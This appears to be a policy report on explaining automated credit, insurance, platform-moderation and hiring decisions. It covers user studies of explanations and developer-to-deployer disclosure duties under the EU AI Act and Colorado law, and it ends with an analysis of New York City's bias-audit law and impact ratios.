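The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less well. Nair and colleagues offer some evidence on a milder restriction. They trained two neural networks on their simulated customers. One could learn any pattern, while in the other, six of the ten entries could affect predicted risk in only one direction, so that more late payments, for example, could never make an applicant look safer. Given one new customer who defaulted and one who did not, the restricted network rated the defaulter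 as riskier 79.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the unrestricted one. The restriction did not reduce accuracy here, but the difference is small. Lin and Wang's models varied between 77.4% and 78.1% on the same measure when only the random seed changed. The restricted network is also still too complicated to read, and the researchers needed Shapley values to explain it. Their result supports ruling out absurd patterns, but lenders cannot infer from it how much accuracy they would lose by using a scorecard.

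A scorecard can miss an effect that changes direction. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated population, a young credit file was a good sign for heavy card users and a bad sign for others. A scorecard's weight of evidence gives the file's age the same value for both groups. Among applicants for whom the file's age mattered, that value pointed in the right direction only 28% of the time. Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately built this pattern into the simulation, so it doesn't show how often real borrowers behave that way.

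Scorecards can also treat two almost identical applicants differently, because they usually sort values into bands and the applicants may fall on either side of a boundary. Nair and colleagues see no way to justify this to the person who was refused. They make the same criticism of models built from decision trees, so a lender would not avoid the problem by switching to gradient boosting.

A lender can use a model that falls between a plain scorecard and an opaque network. Nair and colleagues also describe models that add up the effects of single entries and of selected pairs. They divide each pair's effect between its two entries, as they do with other models, but a lender could instead report the pair as one reason. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, "high card use with a short credit history" would then come first on the notice with 4, ahead of late payments with 3, and the applicant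 would know to check the card entry.

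## Do the people who receive explanations understand and use them?

In experiments, explanations help people predict what a system will do, but often only slightly. People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor measure of how much they have learned from it. When customers asked European insurers about automated pricing, most got only part of an answer. Some of the largest online platforms have justified millions of decisions with a few stock sentences.

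### What people learn

Few researchers test their explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explaining AI. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, included a study with human participants.

In one of the more careful experiments, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022, *Features of Explainability*) compared counterfactual explanations with plain reasons. They showed 127 people, recruited online, a simulated app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. The app used five facts about each drinker: units of alcohol, body weight, hours spent drinking, sex, and whether the stomach was full.

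Participants first guessed whether the app would say each of 40 drinkers was over or under the limit. After each guess, they saw the correct answer and a short text. For a drinker named John, one group read that he would have been under the limit with three units instead of four, another read that he was over the limit because he drank four units, and the last read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new drinkers without help.

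| Text shown | Correct answers, both rounds | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Reason | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group got about four more of the 80 questions right than the group that saw only the result. The reason group scored in between, not significantly different from either. No group did very well, given that guessing "over" or "under" would get about half the questions right. Participants rated the reasons lowest for satisfaction and trust, although people who read them predicted no worse than people who got no explanation.

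Between the two rounds, all groups improved on questions about sex and stomach, which have only two possible values, but not on questions about units, weight or time. Credit files are mostly amounts and lengths of time, so people may find entries like Ana's late payments and card balances hardest to learn about.

Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw rules contrasting one dose with another said they understood the app better, but they predicted its advice no better than people who saw no explanation. They also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

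Counterfactuals do not always work better than other explanations. In a loan experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants who saw counterfactuals understood the explanations less well than those who saw explanations based on the loan's features, though this measure appears to rest on participants' own judgement of what they understood. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that chess players who got explanations they could act on did significantly better on later puzzles than players who got empty ones. But unlike a chess player, who can try out advice at once, a refused borrower may have to wait months to find out whether it worked.

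### From understanding to action

People may understand a change that an explanation suggests and still be unwilling to make it. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 41 people spent two days evaluating suggested changes in realistic credit scenarios. The results support measuring each change by how much of a burden it would be for the particular person, as Barocas and colleagues had urged. They show which advice people prefer, but not whether anyone would follow it after actually being refused credit.

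Readers also infer more from an explanation than it states. An applicant who learns that a certain income and account balance would have brought approval will assume that higher figures would too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that this assumption can be false for a complex model, and proposes that lenders attach a card stating which conclusions hold.

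Contesting a decision is harder still. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, imagine an applicant who is refused a loan and learns that asking for a larger one would have improved her chances. This seems absurd, so she may rightly conclude that the model has made a mistake. But the mistake may be in how the model treats larger loans, and the decision to refuse hers may still be correct. They argue that common explanation methods reveal only that the model errs somewhere near her case, even to someone with sound intuitions.

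They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- incorrect data about the applicant;
- a fact the lender overlooked that outweighs the others;
- conflicting predictions from other models that are just as well supported.

Ana could find the first kind of evidence in her file, which contains the outdated card balance. Her hospital letters might count as the second. An explanation of the model provides neither. She could hardly get the third kind without help from the bank or the scoring firm, which would have to train and compare several models. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence.

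### Do empty explanations reassure people?

If people accept any reason at all, boilerplate explanations could calm them without informing them. The best-known evidence that people do this comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which experimenters asked people in photocopier queues to let them go first. A later paper, *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, reports the results. When the experimenter gave no reason for copying five pages, 60% of people agreed. With "because I'm in a rush", 94% did. With "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in the queue, 93% agreed.

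Writers often cite this result with more confidence than it deserves. The blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) reports 1,514 citations, some of them quite uncritical. It also identifies a partial replication, Folkes (1985), *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, which reports four studies. In one, with 82 people at copiers, agreement depended on the kind of reason the experimenter gave, so people apparently did listen. Langer and colleagues expected mindless agreement mainly when a request took little effort to grant, and a refused loan matters far more to the person hearing the reason than such a request does.

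Software may have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested a program that recommended food. Participants got a real explanation, an empty one or none, and the empty explanations appeared to produce about as much trust as the real ones. But the experiment had only 30 participants in three groups, so a difference in trust could easily have gone unnoticed.

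The results of other experiments vary. *Beyond Satisfaction* reviews one in which empty explanations raised trust when people thought the explanations came from a human, but not when they thought a machine produced them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI's prediction when it came with a bogus explanation than when it came with none. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised the trust participants reported, and they lowered it for the most accurate system.

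Empty explanations therefore reassure some people in some settings, but nobody yet knows how often they would reassure a refused borrower. Ana can't judge her score for herself the way a listener can judge a song.

She would also see only one letter. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people judge the justice of automated decisions. The style of explanation affected participants' judgments mainly when they saw several styles. A lender that sends every customer the same poor kind of notice may therefore hear few complaints about it, because its customers have never seen a better one.

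### What insurers told customers who asked

The GDPR allows a more realistic test, in which customers request an explanation and researchers grade the replies. Between December 2018 and May 2021, volunteers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden asked 26 home insurers for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in setting their premiums. Two companies did not reply. Most of the others named some of the data they used, most often the address, but they rarely explained how much each item counted. None explicitly told the customer how different data would have changed the price. Two Danish companies did disclose the exact discounts in their calculations.

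Several insurers replied that they had not made an automated decision. A Finnish company wrote that a price is an offer, not a decision. Another said that an employee took part in the calculation and made the final decision. Both replies may be correct, in which case the insurers may have told customers more than the GDPR required. The researchers were confident of a breach at only three companies, in each case because the company replied late or not at all.

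The insurers wrote these answers before the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so they might do better now. Only one customer approached each company, so we don't know whether another customer would have received the same reply. The researchers did not test whether the volunteers understood what they received. In a smaller German study, twelve people asked their household insurers for the same kind of information and then gave interviews. Some insurers had designed the process in ways that made the information harder to get.

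### Reasons by the billion

The EU's Digital Services Act has created a far larger collection of explanations. Under Article 17, an online platform that removes a post, hides a product or suspends an account must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts, the rule the user broke, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision. Platforms also send an anonymised version to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026.

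Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. One compulsory field asks for the facts and circumstances behind the decision and allows up to 5,000 characters. The platforms filled it in as follows:

| Platform | Facts given for the decision |
|---|---|
| Google Shopping | The same general paragraph in 99.5% of statements |
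| TikTok | A sentence saying that it had investigated on its own initiative, in 98.5% |
| Facebook and Instagram | One of two sentences, saying that the content or the account violated the terms of use |
| AliExpress | Often something specific, such as a seller's choice of the wrong brand name |

Repeated wording can still be useful. Google Shopping often gave "promotional overlay on image" as the rule a seller had broken. Thousands of sellers can receive that phrase and each know what to remove from the picture. Facebook, however, cited the same section of its terms every time, which would not tell a user what was wrong with a post.

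Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, looked more closely at 25 statements, each from a different platform. In 18 of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free-text field explained why the item broke the rule. The one statement that passed both readings named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use. Another platform had filled the compulsory field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty", which an automatic check for blank fields would accept.

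The sample is tiny, and 23 of the statements date from one day. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes checked the grades. None of the statements included instructions for appealing, but the database has no field for them. Both analyses used the public entries, and the messages that platforms sent to users may contain more information.

The form may be partly responsible. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with platforms' own terms and found that the two often cover different subjects. Some platforms may choose a catch-all category because nothing else fits. American lenders face a similar temptation with the sample form in Regulation B.

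### What would show that credit notices work

An American credit notice can help applicants only if they read it. The experiments with drinkers, recipes and songs cannot show whether applicants do, because none of the participants had received a refusal letter.

A lender could test whether people understand and use explanations by sending a short sample-form notice to a random half of the people it refuses and a specific one, with amounts and dates, to the rest. It could then ask some of them why they were refused. Over the following year, researchers could count how many people in each group ordered the free credit report, disputed an entry, had it corrected and got a loan. The random split is needed because people dispute credit reports for many reasons, so the total number of disputes would not show what effect the notices had.

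### The case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that laws requiring companies to inform people generally fail, and doubted that such notices could be made to work. A notice works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read, understand and use it.

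They thought the last step was the least realistic, because people don't want to study every decision they make. A single disclosure is often too long to absorb, and even short ones add up to more than anyone could read. Simpler wording helps little when the subject is complicated. Lawmakers keep passing disclosure rules anyway, because they cost the government little and few people object. Experience with cookie notices supports this view, since many Europeans find them tedious and click them away.

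The platform statements and the insurers' replies also fit the argument, as do the credit explanations that Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". But people are more likely to understand and use a refusal notice than most other disclosures. Many of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's examples are documents people receive before anything goes wrong, such as loan contracts and medical consent forms. Ana's letter would be short and about something that had just happened to her.

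A notice could also do some good even if she never read it. To write it, the bank has to find out why its software refused her, and its staff may discover a factor they cannot defend. Górski cites surveys suggesting that legal requirements are among the main reasons financial institutions adopt internal rules on explaining AI, and that without such requirements, organisations tend to settle for tools that work. But a duty to give reasons works as a discipline only if a company takes a risk by giving false or empty ones. TikTok could meet the database's requirement for facts with one sentence, without anyone considering the individual video.

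Lawyers and advisers can somewhat increase the risk that a poor explanation will be challenged. A debt adviser who sees fifty notices from one bank, all giving the same two reasons, has grounds for suspicion that no single applicant has. The drivers who took Uber to court in Amsterdam also won information that few of them could have obtained alone.

Expert readers need usable information too. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal experts to assess explanations of a credit decision. One gave a rule with conditions such as "checking_account <= 0.16", followed by the change that would have led to approval, a value above 0.50. A lawyer cannot tell from those numbers how much money the applicant had or needed. Ana's adviser would want the amounts in dollars, the bank's cut-off and a copy of her file.

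## What must the developer hand over so that the deployer can explain?

The EU's AI Act and a new Colorado law both require developers to give deployers written information about their systems. In the EU this means instructions for interpreting a system's output, and in Colorado it includes whatever a deployer reasonably needs to write its notices. Neither law clearly requires a developer to supply the reasons for one person's result. A developer that built its product on another company's language model may be unable to find those reasons itself.

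### Four duties in the AI Act

Suppose Ana applies for a new job. The employer receives 310 applications and ranks them with a tool from a software company, which built the tool on a third firm's language model. The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use and lists it in Annex III, alongside credit scoring, school admissions and public benefits. Four articles deal with information about such a tool:

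| Article | Who informs whom | What they must provide | Start date in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | The maker of a general-purpose model informs companies that build on it | Technical documentation | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on sale) |
| 13 | The system's developer informs the deployer | Instructions for use | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(11) | The deployer informs the affected person | Notice that it uses a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
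| 86 | The deployer informs the affected person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks. Its maker must document it well enough for other companies to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. Required items include the model's size, the kinds of input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. None of the required items covers why the model produced a particular output. Makers of free, open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

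Article 13 comes closer to what Ana needs. The software company must design its tool so that the employer can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the tool's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A company whose tool produces only a ranking might argue that this last item does not apply. The employer could answer that nobody can interpret a bare ranking, so the tool breaks the design requirement. The Act does not define how much transparency is enough.

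The employer's notice to Ana can be very short, since Article 26(11) requires the employer only to tell her that it is using the system. According to the preamble, the employer should also describe the system's purpose and mention her right to an explanation. If employers follow this advice, applicants will learn about the right without having to look for it, which the GDPR does not ensure.

### What Article 86 covers

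Article 86 gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. This right applies if the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure such as power grids. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions.

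The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it. If the tool ranked Ana 74th and the recruiter opened only the first 20 applications, software alone has arguably rejected her, so she can use the GDPR. If the recruiter read her application and turned her down partly because of her rank, the GDPR probably doesn't help, and Article 86 applies instead. Article 86 should therefore matter most in areas such as hiring, where people usually make the final choice and no other EU law requires an explanation. Loans are different because the new credit rules require one.

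The employer might reply to Ana, "The tool ranked you 74th of 310, and your rank counted against you." This describes the tool's role, but it may not give the "main elements" of the decision. The preamble states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and Ana cannot challenge a rank if she does not know what produced it. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but it has not yet interpreted Article 86.

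### Has the right started?

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the application of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. It did not postpone or change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Read by itself, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

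Someone rejected by an employer today would struggle to use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The article covers high-risk systems, but lawmakers have postponed the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk. The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle, because it exempts developers and deployers of high-risk systems that are on the market or in use before Chapter III's start date, unless the system's design changes significantly after that date. The exemption is from "this Regulation", which includes Article 86. No court has ruled on the point, but the right probably has no practical effect yet.

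The exemption could also outlast 2027. If the employer's tool went into use in November 2027 and its design never changed significantly, Ana might never get an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers have no fixed deadline. Software companies often replace the language model inside a product, and courts may have to decide whether that is a significant change in design.

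### A hiring tool built on someone else's model

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into questions that a developer can work through. They chose a hiring tool that relies on another company's language model at several stages, because developers have particular trouble proving that such a tool complies. The company that builds the tool is responsible for the whole system but depends on the model's maker for technical information. Punzi and colleagues warn that if this information is missing, the employer may struggle to oversee the tool, and applicants bear the consequences. The paper illustrates the questions with a simplified example and does not measure how often this happens.

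They divide such a tool's work into five stages, and Ana's application shows where an explanation becomes difficult. In the first stage, parsing, the software extracts job titles, dates and skills from her CV, and anyone can check the result against the original. If the tool recorded her two months in hospital as unemployment, Ana would see the error as soon as someone showed her the record.

In the second stage, the tool turns the text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the job description. In the third stage, it scores the match between the two vectors, *a* and *b*, often by their cosine similarity:

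$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top line is a sum, so the software company can calculate exactly how much each pair of numbers added to Ana's score. A scorecard also adds up points, but its entries have names such as "late payments", whereas the numbers in a vector usually have no name or meaning that an applicant would recognise. Some tools skip this calculation and prompt the language model directly for a recommendation. The model can also write reasons, but they may be false, as the test with mortgage applications showed.

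The fourth stage ranks the applicants, so Ana's place depends on the other 309 scores as well as her own. A recruiter makes the final decision in the fifth stage, and only the employer knows how much the ranking counted.

The developer might be unable to explain the score even if it wanted to help. Punzi and colleagues distinguish between closed models, which companies keep secret, and open ones, which outsiders can inspect but still cannot fully understand. Requiring disclosure can overcome secrecy without making a model easier to understand.

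The software company can still experiment by deleting one line of Ana's CV, scoring the CV again and seeing how far she moves in the ranking. It doesn't need access to the inside of the language model for this, but it does need the version that scored her original CV. If the model's maker has updated the model since Ana applied, the result may not explain her original ranking.

Some employers may paste CVs into a general chatbot instead of using a specialised tool. Under Article 25, such an employer can become the developer of a high-risk system and take on a developer's duties. The chatbot's maker must then cooperate and provide the necessary information, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which a sentence in its terms might be enough to do.

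### Explanation cards

If a developer can analyse its model, it could give the deployer a list of reasons and say when each explanation holds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes cards that would include both.

The researchers give the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank turns her down and tells her she needs a balance of $14,000. She plans to get a better-paid job, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. By then her age and income will also have changed, and some models might refuse her again.

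A card would tell her which changes are safe. To write one, the developer looks for ranges around the suggested file within which the model always approves. If *f*(*x*) is the score for a file *x*, *t* is the cut-off, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits for every entry, the condition is:

$$f(x)\ge t\quad\text{for every }x\text{ with }l<x<u$$

The developer then puts the limits into plain words. The researchers built a sample card for a small model trained on German credit data from the time of the Deutschmark. It contains:

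- the decision and the suggested change, which is to open a savings account and save 100 marks;
- the range in which the advice holds, which is any savings above 100 marks as long as the applicant does not open a checking account;
- the entries that make no difference, namely housing and other loans;
- a warning that a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the result;
- a description of similar applicants who would get the same advice.

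For Ana's car loan, such a card would show that with low credit card balances she would score 580, only 5 points above the bank's cut-off. If each further application for credit lowered her score by 5 points, she could make one more and still qualify, but not two. Her bank could copy this warning into its letter without understanding the model. The bank would have to add its own rule about recent job changes, which the scoring firm's card would leave out.

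Cards would also help a deployer choose between products. Before buying, a bank could see that a model whose cards contain narrow ranges with many exceptions behaves more erratically than one whose cards contain wide ranges. The researchers want to shift responsibility from the reader of an explanation to its provider, because an applicant cannot know whether the bank's model is well behaved. They suggest cards could help companies meet their transparency duties under the AI Act.

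But the Act does not require developers to produce these cards. The instructions under Article 13 cover the system in general, while each card concerns one applicant. The developer would therefore have to supply software that generates the cards. The sample card comes from a decision tree, a simple type of model whose limits are easy to find. The researchers designed the cards for tables of data such as credit files. A CV is free text with no obvious lower and upper limits, so Ana could not expect a similar card from the hiring tool.

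### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in employment, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the main change as a move from duties of care and risk assessments to notices. Davis Polk, another law firm, adds that the new law omits the old one's detailed disclosures to consumers. The 2024 law would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, while the new one requires only a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it.

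Developers must give each deployer:

- a description of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses;
- the categories of data they used to train it, as far as they know them;
- its known limitations;
- instructions for using and monitoring it and for human review;
- the information that the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices.

The last item goes further than anything in Article 13 of the AI Act, because it depends on what the deployer has to tell people. A developer may withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the deployer that it is doing so. It must also report important updates. Both companies must keep records for three years. If these include the system's version numbers, they could show which version ranked Ana, though the statute doesn't expressly require anyone to keep a working copy of it.

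A deployer must announce that it uses such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must write to that person within 30 days. The deployer must describe the decision and the system's role, explain the person's rights, and provide a way to request more information, including the system's name, its developer and the sources of the data. The person can then have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human review. A lender can cover all this in its federal adverse action notice if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements.

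The human reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output. If the supplier cannot identify those factors, the employer cannot offer a review that meets the definition. But the duty applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the employer could argue that the missing information makes a review unreasonable.

The statute has a similar loophole for suppliers. A deployer has to provide details of the system and its data only as far as it receives them from the developer. A company that makes a component is not a developer if someone builds the component into a decision system without the company's actual knowledge. The maker of the language model inside Ana's hiring tool may therefore have no duty to disclose anything, and the employer can then say it never received the details it would need to give her.

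Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before going to court, but not if the violation was knowing or repeated. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little staff, the department will probably check few companies' notices.

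### The draft rules

The statute leaves many details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* shows that the office filed a first draft on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. A revised draft followed on 6 October. The rules were not final by the hearing, so the details below may change.

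The Colorado Department of Law's first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), brings back the requirement to give principal reasons, which the legislature had dropped. A deployer would have to state those reasons specifically, and a reference to its internal standards would not be enough. It would also have to disclose any inference or score it relied on, along with the personal data behind the score. In one example, an employer rejects an applicant because software inferred the applicant's socioeconomic status from job history and location, and the employer has to say so in the notice.

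The draft requires less detail for a reason to count as specific. It accepts "credit score and length of employment" as sufficient. Even if Ana's bank added her score of 540 and listed the data behind it, she would not know how much each entry counted or what score she needed.

Under the draft, developers "should" give deployers instructions, "as appropriate", for working out the primary factors behind an output that influenced a specific decision. This would directly address the deployer's problem, but it is only a recommendation, whereas the draft uses "must" for other duties. The rules on withholding information are stricter. A developer would have to name its legal authority for doing so, and if it claimed a trade secret, it would still have to provide enough information in another form.

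The draft also covers the "midstream developer", a company that builds its product from other companies' decision systems. It would have to make reasonable efforts to get the documentation for those systems and pass it on to its customers. One of the draft's examples is a company that, like the maker of Ana's hiring tool, builds applications on other firms' language models. But such a company can pass on only the documentation that exists, and the language model's maker may not have to write any.

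Businesses objected to the revised draft because it would require deployers to name their data sources and would presume that they know where their suppliers got their data. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said that deployers often cannot trace data that far back. He asked the department to accept categories such as "public records" instead of names, which is hard to reconcile with the statute because it lists "categories" and "sources" separately. His objection to the presumption is stronger, because the statute limits the deployer's duty to what it receives from the developer. But without some such pressure, a deployer has little reason to ask its supplier where the data came from.

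Crenshaw also opposed disclosing scores, arguing that people could use them to work out how a model operates. That is a risk if someone can test many altered files, but people can learn little from a single score. Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for them in comments submitted with two other groups, and also testified at the hearing.

### California and Connecticut

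California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The system's output affected the result and was more than a trivial factor | The system decided without human involvement |
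| Organisations covered | Any size, including nonprofits | Businesses with about $28 million in revenue, data on 100,000 people or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data |
| Notice before use | A short public notice is enough | Must describe the data, the output, the human's role and the alternative |
| After an adverse decision | The deployer writes within 30 days | The person can ask how the system processed their data and what it produced |
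| Human alternative | Review on request, if commercially reasonable | An opt-out or an appeal to a person, with exceptions |

A person who asks in California may learn more than one who receives Colorado's notice, because the business must explain how the system used their data to produce its output. But many people will not be entitled to ask. If a recruiter knows how to interpret Ana's ranking, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to disregard it, the California rules do not apply, even if the recruiter follows the ranking. The GDPR has a similar weakness. Colorado's law would still cover Ana if the ranking affected the result.

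Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 goes further than Colorado's statute on what employers must explain. According to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), which described the bill in May, an employer must state the principal reasons for an adverse automated decision, how far the automated output contributed, and the type and source of the data. Developers must give deployers the information they need for a separate notice about the system's use, its purpose and people's opt-out rights. As the roundup describes it, the developer's duty covers the notice but not the reasons, so an employer may still need a contract that requires the developer to supply them.

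### When the developer does not know either

A contract can require a supplier to share information that it has but would rather withhold. The employer could require the software company to record which version of its software ranked each applicant, keep that version for as long as people can complain, and let the employer resubmit altered CVs. The contract could also set a deadline for the company's answers that leaves the employer time to write to applicants within Colorado's 30 days.

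Further up the supply chain, Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a high-risk system's developer and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule. But the agreement has to cover only what the developer needs for its own duties, and Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer. The Act also still protects the suppliers' trade secrets.

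Contracts generally bind only the companies that sign them. The employer cannot normally enforce the software company's agreement with the model's maker, and Ana cannot enforce either contract. A large bank may be able to negotiate good terms, but a small employer will probably have to accept the standard ones. Colorado's statute voids clauses that would make one company cover the damages for another's own unlawful discrimination, so a developer cannot pass that risk on to its customers by contract. The statute does not restrict most other terms, so an employer could still try to make its supplier pay if the reasons are inaccurate.

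If nobody in the chain knows why the tool ranked Ana 74th, the employer can ask for experiments with altered CVs or choose a different tool. Punzi and colleagues describe older, fairly transparent tools that compare weighted keywords but capture little meaning. Such a tool might reject an applicant who wrote "supervised staff" when the advertisement asked for a "team leader".

The employer could also use the language model only for parsing, and score the resulting record with a short list of point values. It could then tell Ana that it had counted two years of relevant experience and wanted three. She could check the record against her CV and point out a job that the software had left out. Scoring this way might miss talents that a language model would detect, but the employer could explain every rejection at this stage without asking its supplier.

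Under the GDPR, an employer whose software rejects applicants before anyone reads their CVs already owes them an explanation, and the Court of Justice has refused to accept complexity as an excuse. If such an employer keeps the opaque ranking, it would not meet that duty by telling Ana that nobody knows what produced it, even if that is true.

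## What does a mandatory bias audit explain, and to whom?

A mandatory bias audit gives the public statistics on how different groups fare when a company uses certain software, but it does not explain to a rejected applicant why the software ranked her low. The best-studied example is New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city has enforced it since 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Few employers have published an audit, and researchers have found serious gaps in those they could find.

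### Which tools the law covers

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools", which employers use to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day.

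Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that employers covered by New York City's AI hiring law don't have to offer another way of applying unless some other law requires one, for example for a disabled applicant. Someone who objects to the tool may therefore have to look for a different job. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates applicants' rights when it describes the notice as informing people of a right to opt out.

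The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. If Ana's would-be employer were in New York and its recruiter opened only the 20 top-ranked applications out of 310, the rank alone would exclude the other 290, so the law would apply. If the recruiter instead read all 310 and treated the rank as one of five equal criteria, the same software would not need an audit.

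Groves and colleagues (2024) add in *Auditing Work* that the law covers only tools in which a machine sets at least some of the weights. A tool is exempt if a person sets them all, even with the intent to discriminate. An employer that replaced its opaque ranking with a short list of point values could explain its rejections better, but would probably no longer have to publish how men and women fared. Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Some of these researchers had commented on the draft rules on behalf of civil society groups.

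### How to calculate an impact ratio

The auditor first works out the selection rate for each group, the share of its members whom the tool moves forward. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives the impact ratio. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.40}=0.75$$

American employment regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This tool's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. But the rule is not the legal test of discrimination. An employer may be able to justify a low ratio, and may still be discriminating even if the ratio is high.

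Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scored 0.75, or even 0.2, could post the result and keep using it, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Illinois regulates the outcome directly. Since January 2026, using AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation there, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

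Small groups produce unstable ratios. If ten women and ten men apply and the tool advances three women and four men, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.75, but advancing one more woman would raise it to 1. New York City therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues examined, employers omitted 20% of the ratios under this rule, most of them for Indigenous groups.

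Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. Ana's rank of 74th puts her comfortably in the top half of 310 applicants, so the audit would count her as a success, even though nobody opened her application. Suppose 150 of the applicants were women and 160 were men:

| | Women | Men | Impact ratio for women |
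|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 75 (50%) | 80 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Ranked in the top 20 | 4 (2.7%) | 16 (10%) | 0.27 |

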